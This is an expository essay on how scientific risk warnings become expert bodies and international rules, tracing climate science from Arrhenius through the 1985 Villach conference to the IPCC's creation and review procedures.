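# How Scientific Warnings of Risk Become Expert Bodies and International Governance

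## What it means for a warning to be institutionalised

A scientific warning becomes institutionalised when an organisation with a mandate, a budget and staff takes on the danger as continuing work, so that attention to it no longer depends on the researchers who raised it. Some warnings reach this stage quickly. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published a paper arguing that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed a treaty with binding limits on them. Every country has since ratified it, which the United Nations Environment Programme, UNEP (2018), describes as rare. Scientists in the 1980s also worked extensively on the nuclear winter hypothesis, that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet after a nuclear war, but governments set up no standing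 body in that decade to keep the question under review. Warnings about climate change, genetic engineering, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence have each been institutionalised to some degree.

### Five stages

A warning that goes the whole way may pass through five stages.

1. A published claim. A researcher names a mechanism and a harm in enough detail for other specialists to check both. Nobody in government need have read it.
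2. Replication and dispute. Other groups repeat the work, get different numbers and argue about them, and people with something to lose join in. During the 1970s, by UNEP's account, estimates of future ozone loss swung widely from year to year, and some people used the swings to cast doubt on the whole hypothesis.
3. A first official assessment. A government or an international organisation asks for a review, so that the claim now has an official addressee. For climate the UN General Assembly did this in 1974, when it called on the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, to study climate change. The experts' report of 1977 reaffirmed that scientists expected greenhouse warming.
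4. A standing expert body, meaning a permanent group of specialists with a mandate to assess or advise. The mark of this stage is repetition: the body has to report again whether or not the subject is in the news, and it outlasts its first members.
5. International rules. States accept obligations towards one another, which can be as light as a duty to share data or as heavy as a numerical limit on a substance.

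Few cases go through these stages in order. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius described a human-made greenhouse effect in 1896. According to Tora Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, a history of how the UN's climate panel came about, his colleagues discussed the idea for a few years but lacked the data to settle it. Climate research then consisted of side projects for half a century, so the warning was stalled at the second stage. Climate later went through the fourth stage twice, because governments found the first expert body inadequate and replaced it within a few years. On ozone, UNEP had a committee issuing regular reports while the methods for estimating the damage were still early in development, and the first ozone treaty called for further scientific assessment, so some of the rules came before some of the science. How far a warning gets is a poor guide to whether it is true, since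 a correct one can stall early for lack of measurements.

### What an assessment is

A scientific assessment is an organised review of existing knowledge on a question, which specialists prepare for people who have a decision to make. It reports no new experiments. Skodvin takes her definition from *Discerning Experts* (2019), a study of scientific assessment by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues. Under that definition, assessors also judge the quality of the evidence and offer findings relevant to solving the problem, while a literature survey need not do either. Assessment is less distinct from research than the definition suggests. In CAI's *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019), a radio interview about the book, Oreskes argued that combining information from many fields produces insights that no single field provides.

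Expert assessment is older than environmental politics. Early forms date from the nineteenth century, when vaccination was one of the main subjects on which governments wanted expert judgement. After 1945, assessment in the United States developed alongside the national security state. Oreskes also dates the push for consensus to the postwar years, when scientists began to fear that if they disagreed publicly, people would think they didn't know their subject or opponents would exploit the differences. Skodvin adds another motive for seeking consensus, which is that officials who would have to pay for action may treat disagreement among experts as a reason to wait.

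International environmental assessments began in the 1970s. *40 years of global environmental assessments* (Jabbour and Flachsland, 2017) ties their origin closely to the rise of environmental diplomacy. In 1972 the UN held its first large conference on the human environment, in Stockholm, and created UNEP, whose mandate included continually assessing the state of the global environment. *The future of Global Environmental Assessments*, a 2026 review by Bennett, Reid and colleagues, dates the first global assessment, on cross-border air pollution, to 1977 and counts more than 140 since.

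Early assessments each dealt with one narrow problem and drew on few disciplines. By 2000 they also covered social science and possible responses, and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 ran 34 regional and local studies alongside its global one and issued five summaries for different readers. Jabbour and Flachsland, cited by Bennett and colleagues, reviewed 20 assessments and found that the number of objectives and questions per assessment rose significantly while the number of authors hardly changed. Modern global assessments are therefore slow and cumbersome, and a copy designed for a fast-moving danger would have the same problem.

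### Who sits on the body, and what states have promised

Expert bodies differ in who their members are. The members of an independent panel are individuals serving in a personal capacity. For example, three international organisations each nominated two experts to the 1986 Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. The members of an intergovernmental body are states, even when scientists do the work. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), established in 1988. Skodvin distinguishes intergovernmental assessments from international ones, which are those whose scientists come from several countries. In an intergovernmental assessment, governments choose whom to nominate, so scientific merit need not be the main criterion. Governments can also influence the work directly, which can weaken its scientific authority, and the experts gain a direct channel back to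 governments.

A separate question is how much a government has bound itself to do. Advice leaves it free to do nothing, and the IPCC's reports are advice in this sense. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves the details to later agreements; InforMEA's *framework convention*, an entry in the glossary of a UN portal on environmental treaties, describes it as an organisational framework for those agreements. A protocol, in the sense that matters here, is one of the later agreements, and it can contain specific limits. (Treaty lawyers use the word for several other instruments too.)

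The ozone treaties provide an example of each. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), states aim under the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 to cooperate on observation, research and the exchange of information, and to adopt measures against activities likely to harm the ozone layer. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* recounts that states had failed to agree on specific controls. The convention has no legally binding reduction goals; the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 added them. A framework convention is still legally binding, but it sets no numerical target that a state could miss. States can also move faster than the two-step design implies. They adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force.

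### Three ideas about how expertise reaches governments

Most theories of international politics assume that governments know what their interests are. On an unfamiliar technical problem they may not. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, built on that observation the idea of an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members have four things in common:

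- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and hence about which policies would affect it;
- standards for deciding whether a piece of knowledge is valid;
- a policy enterprise, meaning practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

Experts who agree on the science do not necessarily form an epistemic community. A chemist who measures chlorofluorocarbons may share the community's causal beliefs and standards without belonging to it, because she has no view on regulation. The term also covers more than scientists. Haas's contributors applied it to food aid and trade in services as well as to whaling, ozone and nuclear arms control. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research was limited to groups of scientists and to single cases.

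In Haas's account, officials turn to experts when they are uncertain, either because their state's success depends on what other states choose or because they can only partly estimate the consequences of its actions. They want an explanation of how some physical or social process works, which raw data cannot give them. The experts may tell them directly where the national interest lies, or may point out features of the problem that let officials work it out for themselves. Officials in one country then influence those in another. If members of the expert network also win positions in ministries and international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem becomes routine there, and Haas expected the resulting cooperation to persist even after the balance of power that once compelled it had shifted. But he thought that how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on the distribution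 of power among states. One study in his volume, of the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement could have influence only in areas away from political conflict.

Whereas epistemic communities are networks of people, boundary organisations are institutions that stand between scientists and politicians. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for them. First, the organisation provides an occasion for making things that each side can use for its own purposes, such as a patent, which lets a scientist establish priority and a politician measure what research money has bought. Second, people from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate. Third, the organisation has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

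Most of the theory depends on the last criterion. Guston borrows it from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent but cannot see everything the agent knows or does. A boundary organisation has two principals that supply the resources it needs, and it stays stable by satisfying both. The Health Effects Institute, which funds and reviews research on air pollution, gets its money jointly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry, so that neither can easily dismiss its findings as the other's. Dependence on two principals is also a weakness. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, had a reputation for political neutrality, but a new majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline. Guston and colleagues called their five case studies a plausibility probe and did not set out to test whether such organisations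 improve the flow of knowledge.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes three qualities by which readers judge an assessment. It introduces them with a thought experiment in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The advice is useful only if it answers a question that the decision maker faces, and this relevance is called salience. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker has to choose whom to believe, and so must judge credibility, which is whether the information meets scientific standards. If a second decision maker with other interests is involved, each will also judge the legitimacy of the process, which is whether it considered their concerns and treated them fairly.

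Each audience judges all three qualities for itself, so a report can have them in Washington and lack them in Harare. Audiences often cannot check the science, so they judge its credibility by who took part or which organisation backed the work. Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach a minimum level of all three qualities at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience. Its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

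Improving one quality can damage another. When officials help frame the questions, the answers become more relevant but start to look political. Scientists who shut officials out protect their credibility but may answer questions nobody asked. Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds exist but not where they lie, so it is easier to explain a failed assessment afterwards than to predict one.

### Jasanoff's objection

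Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, disputes the assumption behind all of these ideas that the boundary between science and policy is obvious. In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, Jasanoff (1987) studied American disputes over the regulation of carcinogens and found that scientists, officials and interest groups each tried to draw the line where it suited them, because they were competing for the right to interpret the evidence. People argue over whether a question is "risk assessment" or "risk management" because the first label gives the decision to scientists and the second gives it to officials.

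Her later study of the EPA shows this process. Congress had told the agency to prevent future harm as well as clean up existing pollution, and a federal court ruled in 1976 that it could act without scientific certainty. The agency therefore had to answer questions that researchers had no settled way to answer, such as how to measure a rat's exposure to formaldehyde, and had to do so in public proceedings where opponents could attack every choice. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) argues that under this pressure the agency came to defend its science less by the truth of its findings and more by the procedures behind them, while the public continued to demand knowledge free of politics.

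Pohl (2008), in *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research*, reports Jasanoff's view that drawing the line is indispensable under uncertainty, because decisions would otherwise stall. But she argues that people draw the line and could have drawn it elsewhere. In the five stages, deciding when a dispute is settled enough for an official assessment is therefore partly a political choice. She has since offered a practical checklist in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*: who posed the questions, who claims expertise and on what authority, what evidence they use, who oversees them, what openings exist for opposing views, and how the process settles disagreements.

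*When Does Science Matter?* (Lidskog and Sundqvist, 2015) reports that scholars of international relations, Haas's field, hold that science gains influence by staying away from policy until researchers have reached consensus. If Jasanoff is right that science and policy are entangled well before then, it would be more honest to let the public see how experts come to agree. Oreskes thinks this openness would strengthen trust, and says the evidence supports her. Haas (2019) accepts much of the sociologists' description of how consensus forms but doubts the remedy. He compares it to the scene in *The Wizard of Oz* in which the dog pulls back the curtain. People who see how contingent expert agreement is, he argues, may reject it outright. He also points out that pollsters have good data on how much confidence people have in science but very little on why they have it.

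## Climate change from Arrhenius to the Villach conference, 1896 to 1985

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate in 1896, after about a year of calculating by hand. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a report that Charney, Arakawa and seven colleagues wrote for the White House in 1979, gave the best-known estimate of the twentieth century. The IPCC published its current range in 2021.

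| Year | Who | Method | Warming for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius | Hand calculation from measurements of the Moon's infrared radiation | 5 to 6 °C |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar | Hand calculation with newer data on absorption | 2 °C |
| 1967 | Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald | Computer model of a single column of air | 2.4 °C |
| 1979 | Charney and colleagues | Review of three-dimensional computer models | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, most probably near 3 °C |
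| 2021 | IPCC | Physics, observed warming and past climates combined | 2.5 to 4 °C (at least a two in three chance), best estimate 3 °C |

### The calculation

The modern calculation starts with radiative forcing, the extra energy that the added gas keeps in the climate system, in watts per square metre (W/m²). For carbon dioxide a standard approximation is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C0)

where C0 is the starting concentration, C is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, C/C0 is 2 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the forcing is about 3.7 W/m². Charney and colleagues used about 4 W/m² and trusted that figure to within 25 per cent.

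Multiplying the forcing by the degrees of warming per watt gives the temperature change. At 0.8 °C per W/m², a doubling of carbon dioxide leads to 3.7 × 0.8, or about 3 °C. The multiplier is hard to determine. If nothing but temperature changed, the planet would warm by only about 0.3 °C per W/m², or 1.1 °C for a doubling. The rest comes from feedbacks, which are changes that the warming itself sets off. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. Clouds can either increase or reduce the warming. A multiplier of 0.4 yields the bottom of Charney's range and one of 1.2 yields the top, so most of the disagreement since 1979 has been about feedbacks rather than carbon dioxide.

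Carbon dioxide's effect on temperature is logarithmic, so each doubling has the same effect as the one before. Arrhenius had already found this pattern in his results, where the temperature rose by roughly equal steps each time carbon dioxide increased by the same ratio.

### Why Arrhenius's claim was set aside

Arrhenius mainly wanted to explain the ice ages. He thought people would take centuries or millennia to double the carbon dioxide in the air, and he welcomed the prospect because crops would grow further north, according to *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays. So even readers who believed him had no reason to act quickly.

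Many scientists did not believe Arrhenius. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a laboratory tube hardly changed how much infrared radiation got through. The carbon dioxide already in the air seemed to absorb nearly all the infrared it could, and water vapour seemed to block much the same wavelengths. Other scientists expected the oceans, which hold far more carbon than the air, to take up whatever people added. No one had yet shown that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

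In 1938 Callendar, a British steam engineer, reopened the question by arguing that carbon dioxide had increased and that the increase had warmed the world. His audience accepted that the world was warming, but doubted that carbon dioxide had increased and largely dismissed the claim that it had caused the warming. American and Swedish scientists were more receptive than British ones.

In the 1950s the physicist Gilbert Plass answered the absorption objection using better spectral data and a computer. Heat passes upward through the atmosphere from layer to layer and escapes to space only from the height where the air above is thin enough to let it out. Extra carbon dioxide raises that height. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less energy than it receives until everything below has warmed. There is also little water vapour at that altitude to mask the effect. Adding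 carbon dioxide therefore warms the surface even if, as Ångström thought, the lower atmosphere is already nearly opaque.

### How the rise became a measured fact

In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, refuted the argument about the oceans by showing that the chemistry of seawater limits how much carbon dioxide it absorbs. When the concentration in the air rises by 10 per cent, the dissolved carbon in surface water rises by only about 1 per cent. Much of the carbon dioxide people emitted could therefore stay in the air for a long time. Revelle and Suess wrote that humanity was carrying out "a large scale geophysical experiment" (quoted in Skodvin).

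Finding out whether carbon dioxide was accumulating in the atmosphere required precise measurements in clean air over many years. Charles David Keeling took such measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and by 1961 his data showed a steady rise. According to the International Science Council, the money to start them came from the International Geophysical Year (IGY) of 1957–58, a programme in which scientists from more than 60 countries coordinated their observations of the Earth.

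The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), a history of how climate scientists organised themselves, places climate low on the list of priorities for the organisers of the International Geophysical Year (IGY). The organisers hoped to persuade governments to spend an extra billion dollars or so on geophysics. The American and Soviet governments paid partly because global geophysical data had military uses, and partly for prestige. With so much new money, some was bound to reach topics related to climate. The first clear sign that carbon dioxide was rising might otherwise have come a decade or more later. The Keeling record was therefore a by-product of Cold War spending, and no plan for detecting climate change would have produced it in 1957.

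The measurements gave later assessors a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that did not depend on models. Charney and colleagues reported that the concentration rose from about 314 parts per million (ppm) in 1958 to 334 ppm in 1979. The increase corresponded to 42 billion tonnes of carbon, while people had burned fossil fuels containing about 78 billion tonnes over the same years. The ocean and land were evidently absorbing a good deal of the carbon, but far from all of it.

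### What climate science borrowed from weather forecasting

Climate scientists had no strong organisation of their own and used that of the weather forecasters. The directors of national weather services had cooperated since 1879 through a loose association without official status. In 1951 the WMO, whose members were states, replaced it and soon joined the UN system. Meanwhile, military funding had helped to change forecasting. Skodvin recounts that forecasters began to compute their maps from equations instead of drawing them by hand, and that climate models came out of these forecasting programs. An early one, Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 model, simulated radiation and rising warm air in a single column of atmosphere. It included the most important feedback by letting water vapour increase with temperature.

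Models needed observations from around the world. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed to the UN General Assembly that nations cooperate in predicting the weather and eventually in controlling it, and he mentioned climate as a side benefit. The WMO formed a task force of two men, Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau and Victor Bugaev, a leader of the Soviet weather service. They organised the World Weather Watch, through which countries exchange readings from ground stations, balloons and satellites. Much of the work was agreeing on standards, such as the hours at which a station measures the wind. Comparable records of the whole planet's temperature depend on such standards.

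In 1967 the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, launched the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP). Its main aim was to forecast daily weather more than two weeks ahead. One scientist recalled that his colleagues thought of global climate as "a very subordinate field". GARP nonetheless gave scientists practice in running large international projects. For its tropical experiment of 1974, 20 nations sent 40 ships and a dozen aircraft to the Atlantic.

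The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin chaired GARP's organising committee from 1968 to 1971. He had first worked on equations for computer weather forecasts, then moved to the chemistry of carbon dioxide in 1957 at the suggestion of his teacher Carl-Gustaf Rossby. Few people knew both fields, but according to the American Institute of Physics, those who chose him cared less about his range than about his ability to listen to people who disagreed and bring them together. Sweden's neutrality also helped. Bolin later sat on Charney's panel, directed the assessment behind the Villach conference and became the IPCC's first chairman.

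International bodies also gave scientists access they lacked at home. The junior officials they knew in their own capitals had little influence on ministers, but some national representatives at UN agencies were sympathetic. Robert White, who ran the US Weather Bureau and then the agency that took over its work, used American commitments to persuade the WMO to act, and used the WMO's commitments in the same way in Washington.

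### Assessments that asked for more research

Two long meetings began the series of modern climate assessments. The Study of Critical Environmental Problems, held over a month at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970, covered climate among other subjects. All but one of the participants lived in the United States. Some of them wanted a more international group, so in 1971 experts from 14 nations met in Stockholm for a Study of Man's Impact on Climate. They could not agree whether greenhouse gases would warm the Earth more than particle pollution would cool it, but they agreed that human activity could shift the climate dangerously within a hundred years. They recommended monitoring and research. Their report was required reading for delegates to the UN's 1972 environment conference.

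By the late 1970s most specialists expected warming, though few people were working on the problem. Scientists published only about 75 papers on climate change in 1975. The National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) pointed out a timing problem, since reliable estimates of the effects of fossil fuels could take decades and replacing those fuels would too.

The WMO convened the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in February 1979. The organisers commissioned review papers in advance and circulated them for criticism, then more than 300 experts from over 50 countries met to draw conclusions from them. The experts could agree only on a "serious concern" that human activities might cause significant changes of climate. The WMO had asked them whether ministers should meet next, but they recommended research instead, which led to the World Climate Programme. All Our Yesterdays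 attributes the weak statement to resistance from sceptical scientists, including John Mason, head of the British weather service.

Charney's panel met for five days that July at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. Its members assumed that carbon dioxide would increase, left economics and energy policy aside, and asked only how well anyone could predict the effect on climate. The more realistic models gave 2 to 3.5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel widened that to 3 °C with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way, so the famous range came from its members' judgement about how far to trust the models. They also searched for any overlooked process that could reduce the warming to almost nothing, and found none.

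The panel found that the upper ocean could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might see no clear sign of it until a large change was already unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board above the panel, concluded in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

A second panel, under Joseph Smagorinsky, reviewed the first panel's findings in 1982 and saw no need to revise them substantially. International experts had met in Villach, Austria, in 1980, under the WMO, UNEP and ICSU, and judged it premature to plan how to manage carbon dioxide.

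### Two American reports in 1983

In 1983 two groups in Washington gave the government very different advice based on roughly the same physics. In the climate chapter of the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), Smagorinsky reprinted the conclusions of both earlier panels and still considered them a sober consensus. But the full committee, under the physicist William Nierenberg, advised against limits on carbon dioxide for the time being. The meteorologist Thomas Malone likewise urged "caution not panic" before Congress in 1984. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes this approach as "wait and see", the policy Suomi had warned about.

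The committee's reasoning was based on politics as well as uncertainty. Its members thought controls would work only if the major nations negotiated a global policy, and they could think of few environmental pacts that had succeeded. They listed the ozone layer among the problems on which even modest progress took decades.

The EPA's *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* assessed which policies would slow the warming over the next 120 years and by how much. Its main author was Stephen Seidel, who had a background in economics, urban studies and law. He and the consultant Dale Keyes expected a rise of 2 °C by about 2040. They calculated that even a ban on coal from 2000 would delay it by only about 15 years. Reagan administration officials called the report "unnecessarily alarmist", according to a Gizmodo interview with Seidel.

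The two reports were closer on policy than their tone suggests, since neither recommended immediate restrictions on fossil fuels. Nierenberg's committee thought there was time to learn more before deciding. Seidel and Keyes thought much of the warming would come whatever governments did, and wanted preparation to start at once. Both views are compatible with the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The climatologist Stephen Schneider later told the US Senate that whether to act is a value judgement, not a scientific one, about which risk one fears more.

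### Villach, October 1985

The scientists who met at Villach in October 1985 went further. The 89 participants came from 29 developed and developing countries and from the three sponsors, again the WMO, UNEP and ICSU. They attended in their personal capacities, though many worked for governments because the WMO and UNEP tended to pick government scientists. ICSU picked mostly academics. James Bruce, a senior Canadian official who chaired the meeting, recalled that the organisers asked everyone to set aside national policy perspectives.

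They had before them an assessment that Bolin had directed in Stockholm since 1982, paid for mainly by UNEP. After a day on the science, with little dissent, they agreed on these points:

- A doubling of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C.
- Sea level would rise by 20 to 140 centimetres.
- Methane, nitrous oxide, chlorofluorocarbons and ozone were together already almost as important as carbon dioxide.
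- The combined gases could therefore equal a doubling as early as 2030.
- The warming so far fitted the theory, but nobody could rigorously attribute it to greenhouse gases alone.

The practical conclusions were new. The participants said it was "no longer a good assumption" that the past climate was a reliable guide to the future, as planners of dams, irrigation and coastal defences assumed. They also said that government policies on energy and emissions could profoundly affect how fast and how much the climate warmed. They asked the sponsors to set up a small task force, which became the advisory group of 1986, and to consider a global convention if necessary.

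Some observers thought this went beyond the evidence. A Christian Science Monitor columnist objected in *Scientists urge nations to plan now for icecap melt* that no scientist could predict with any certainty when the warming would come, and that fear of an uncertain danger was a poor basis for policy. The climatologist Tom Wigley later called the conference a "waffly non-event" and said people had grossly exaggerated its influence.

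### Why 1985 and not 1979

Better knowledge of climate sensitivity cannot explain the outcome at Villach. In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) compared the Villach findings with earlier assessments and found the science much the same. Bolin's team had raised the upper end of Charney's range to 5.5 °C, but the conference restored the original range. The team also expected carbon dioxide to double somewhat later than the 1980 meeting had.

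The estimated date of significant change had moved earlier, because forcings from different gases add up. If the other gases contribute as much as carbon dioxide does, carbon dioxide has to supply only half of the 3.7 W/m². By the formula above, that takes a rise of about 41 per cent instead of 100. A 1985 paper by Veerabhadran Ramanathan and colleagues made this case convincingly. Jill Jäger, who took part, remembered participants realising that significant change could come within 30 to 50 years, in their own lifetimes.

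This explains much of the urgency, but Nierenberg's committee had discussed the other gases in 1983 and still counselled caution. The mix of participants probably mattered too. Besides climate specialists, the sponsors had invited biologists, engineers and officials, who had decisions to make and to whom the point about trace gases was new. An official from Alberta had recently asked Bruce whether the province was wasting money by rescuing farms from drought if the land was going to stay dry. In 1979, by contrast, international scientific bodies still avoided anything that might look partisan. A leader of one ICSU study told journalists to read the report when they asked what governments should do about it, and to read it again when they asked what came next.

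The other change was political. States had adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted to repeat the success with climate. He urged the participants at Villach to discuss the costs and benefits of a radical shift away from fossil fuels. Malone told the meeting that he had reversed his position of a year or so earlier and now thought it was time to begin framing a convention on greenhouse gases. He called the finding on other gases a surprise and also cited the ozone agreement as a sign that people had begun to accept that human activity could change the whole planet. Franz gives the agreement considerable weight for that reason. It had no binding limits on emissions at that point, so the scientists at Villach were encouraged by the fact that states had agreed to a treaty at all.

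## How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was created and how it works

After Villach, Mostafa Tolba wanted a climate treaty, which UNEP's long-range plan of 1985 had called for. He sounded out the WMO and ICSU about one and wrote to George Shultz, the American secretary of state, urging the United States to act. Agrawala traces two bodies to this campaign. The three organisations set up a six-member advisory group within a year, but it achieved little. The IPCC came out of an argument in Washington over how to answer Tolba's letter.

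### The advisory group and the American compromise

The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases dates from July 1986, and its members included Bert Bolin and Syukuro Manabe. It had no budget, no defined set of questions and no duty to report, even to the governing bodies of the organisations that had appointed it. Governments had no say in its priorities and little idea what it was doing. Bolin recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle", and one observer compared its members to private consultants working for three agency heads.

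Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, in Villach in September and in Bellagio, Italy, in November. The participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade and sea level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala objects that the advisory group's busy members had little control over these workshops, so the proposals did not come from the body with the mandate. He also thinks that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make for everyone else.

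Meanwhile an inter-agency board in Washington spent part of 1986 discussing Tolba's letter. Most agencies opposed immediate treaty talks, but for different reasons:

- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report as a basis for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it. The department also had a rival assessment under way, which competed with Villach for the same scientists.
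- The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive.
- The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first and settle the contentious science there.

The agencies agreed to recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing climate change. The Department of Energy got official experts, the White House got time, and the EPA and the State Department got a process that could lead to a treaty. American officials also wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate as he had dominated the ozone negotiations, and proposed that UNEP share the new body with the WMO. The WMO's congress took up the idea in May 1987. About a week later its Executive Council asked the secretary-general to set up the mechanism together with UNEP. (Agrawala dates the council's resolution to early June, Skodvin to May.)

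Officials then spent months designing the panel, mostly in private. Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist working with the American climate programme office, modelled his proposal on an intergovernmental panel that had overseen a GARP experiment in the 1970s. The American representative at the WMO disliked the plan, so the United States never formally submitted it. Instead, the WMO sent governments a slightly modified version. The panel's broad scope came partly from N. Sundararaman, an American official on loan to the WMO. He had started his career on a large US assessment of the early 1970s that covered a problem from the science through to the responses, and he thought climate needed the same treatment. At the panel's first session, Tolba proposed three working groups, on science, impacts and responses. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had arranged beforehand to chair them.

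### Whether the summer of 1988 produced the panel

Agrawala's chronology contradicts the common account that the events of 1988 led to the creation of the IPCC. In June 1988, a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. North America also had severe heat and drought that summer. Political scientists call such a heatwave a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws political attention to a risk already described. Michael Oppenheimer, who attended both the 1987 workshops and the Toronto conference, gave a version of this account in 1989, writing that the Bellagio report had contributed to the conference, which in turn had given impetus to the panel.

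| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1986 | UNEP, the WMO and ICSU set up the advisory group |
| 1986 | American agencies discuss Tolba's letter |
| May to June 1987 | The WMO's congress and Executive Council call for an intergovernmental mechanism |
| September and November 1987 | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio |
| 25 March 1988 | The WMO asks governments whether they want to join a panel |
| June 1988 | Toronto conference, at the start of the hot summer |
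| November 1988 | First session of the IPCC |

The WMO decided to create the panel in 1987, a year before the Toronto conference and the heat of 1988, so neither can explain the decision. They may, however, have affected what the panel became. The 1987 resolution covered only the magnitude, timing and impact of climate change. In the summer of 1988, UNEP and the WMO expanded the scope to include possible responses, and later that year Malta asked the UN General Assembly to have the panel also consider elements of a convention. Agrawala does not attribute either step to the publicity of 1988, though he says it may have raised interest in the new institution.

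He also considers whether governments could have agreed on a climate treaty in 1985 instead. There was enough science to support one, since the evidence was at least as strong as it was for ozone when states adopted the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than it was for acid rain when they signed a treaty on that in 1979. But in both of those cases a coalition of influential governments already wanted an agreement, and no such coalition existed for climate. Any serious response to climate change would also affect the energy supply of every economy, and the Villach experts came mostly from rich countries and represented only themselves.

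Agrawala rejects the idea of a stronger advisory group too quickly. He relies largely on the defects of the actual group, but its sponsors could have given it money, a mandate and a duty to report. To meet the Department of Energy's objection, however, they would have had to include officials, which would have made the group much like an intergovernmental panel. An earlier panel seems less plausible. The WMO had set up expert panels on climate in 1974 and 1975, when the science was too sketchy to interest policymakers. Agrawala thinks the first real opportunity came immediately after Villach in 1985, so governments lost less than two years.

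Accounts differ on what the United States intended. The American Institute of Physics calls the Reagan administration the panel's principal architect and holds that the founders meant to paralyse the panel by requiring consensus, which lets any government block a text. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, allows decisions by a two-thirds majority. Agrawala describes a bargain among agencies that wanted different things. The panel's later output does not show which account is right, because a plan to paralyse it could have failed. According to the American Institute of Physics, such a plan might have failed because nearly all the delegates were scientists, who expect objections to be supported by credible arguments.

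### From outline to approved text

Every five to seven years the IPCC produces an assessment in three volumes, one from each working group, and it writes shorter special reports in between. A volume goes through these steps:

1. Experts meet to work out the scope, and governments agree the chapter outline in a plenary session.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's bureau, a committee of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them. The authors are volunteers.
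3. The authors write a first draft and outside experts comment on it.
4. Experts and governments both comment on a second draft. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.
5. The authors finish the chapters and the summary for policymakers, a short version of the volume, and governments comment on the summary.
6. Government delegates approve the summary line by line, with authors present to check that each sentence still fits the chapters. They accept the full volume without editing it.

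The physical science volume of 2021 had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 publications and received 78,007 review comments. Delegates approved the summary in a two-week online session.

Little of this procedure existed at the start. For the first assessment, in 1990, each working group chose its own form of review, and the group on responses, which lawyers and negotiators dominated, had no review. Industry lobbies and treaty negotiators then began to scrutinise the reports, and in 1993 the panel adopted formal rules. For the second assessment, in 1995, a chapter on impacts might have 20 to 60 expert reviewers. Agrawala, who had worked for the impacts working group, found three weaknesses in the review. American lobbyists submitted identical comments as individuals, through organisations and within the official US response, which made a minority view look common. Reviewers who agreed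 with a conclusion seldom wrote to say so. Chapter authors also had wide discretion over which comments to act on.

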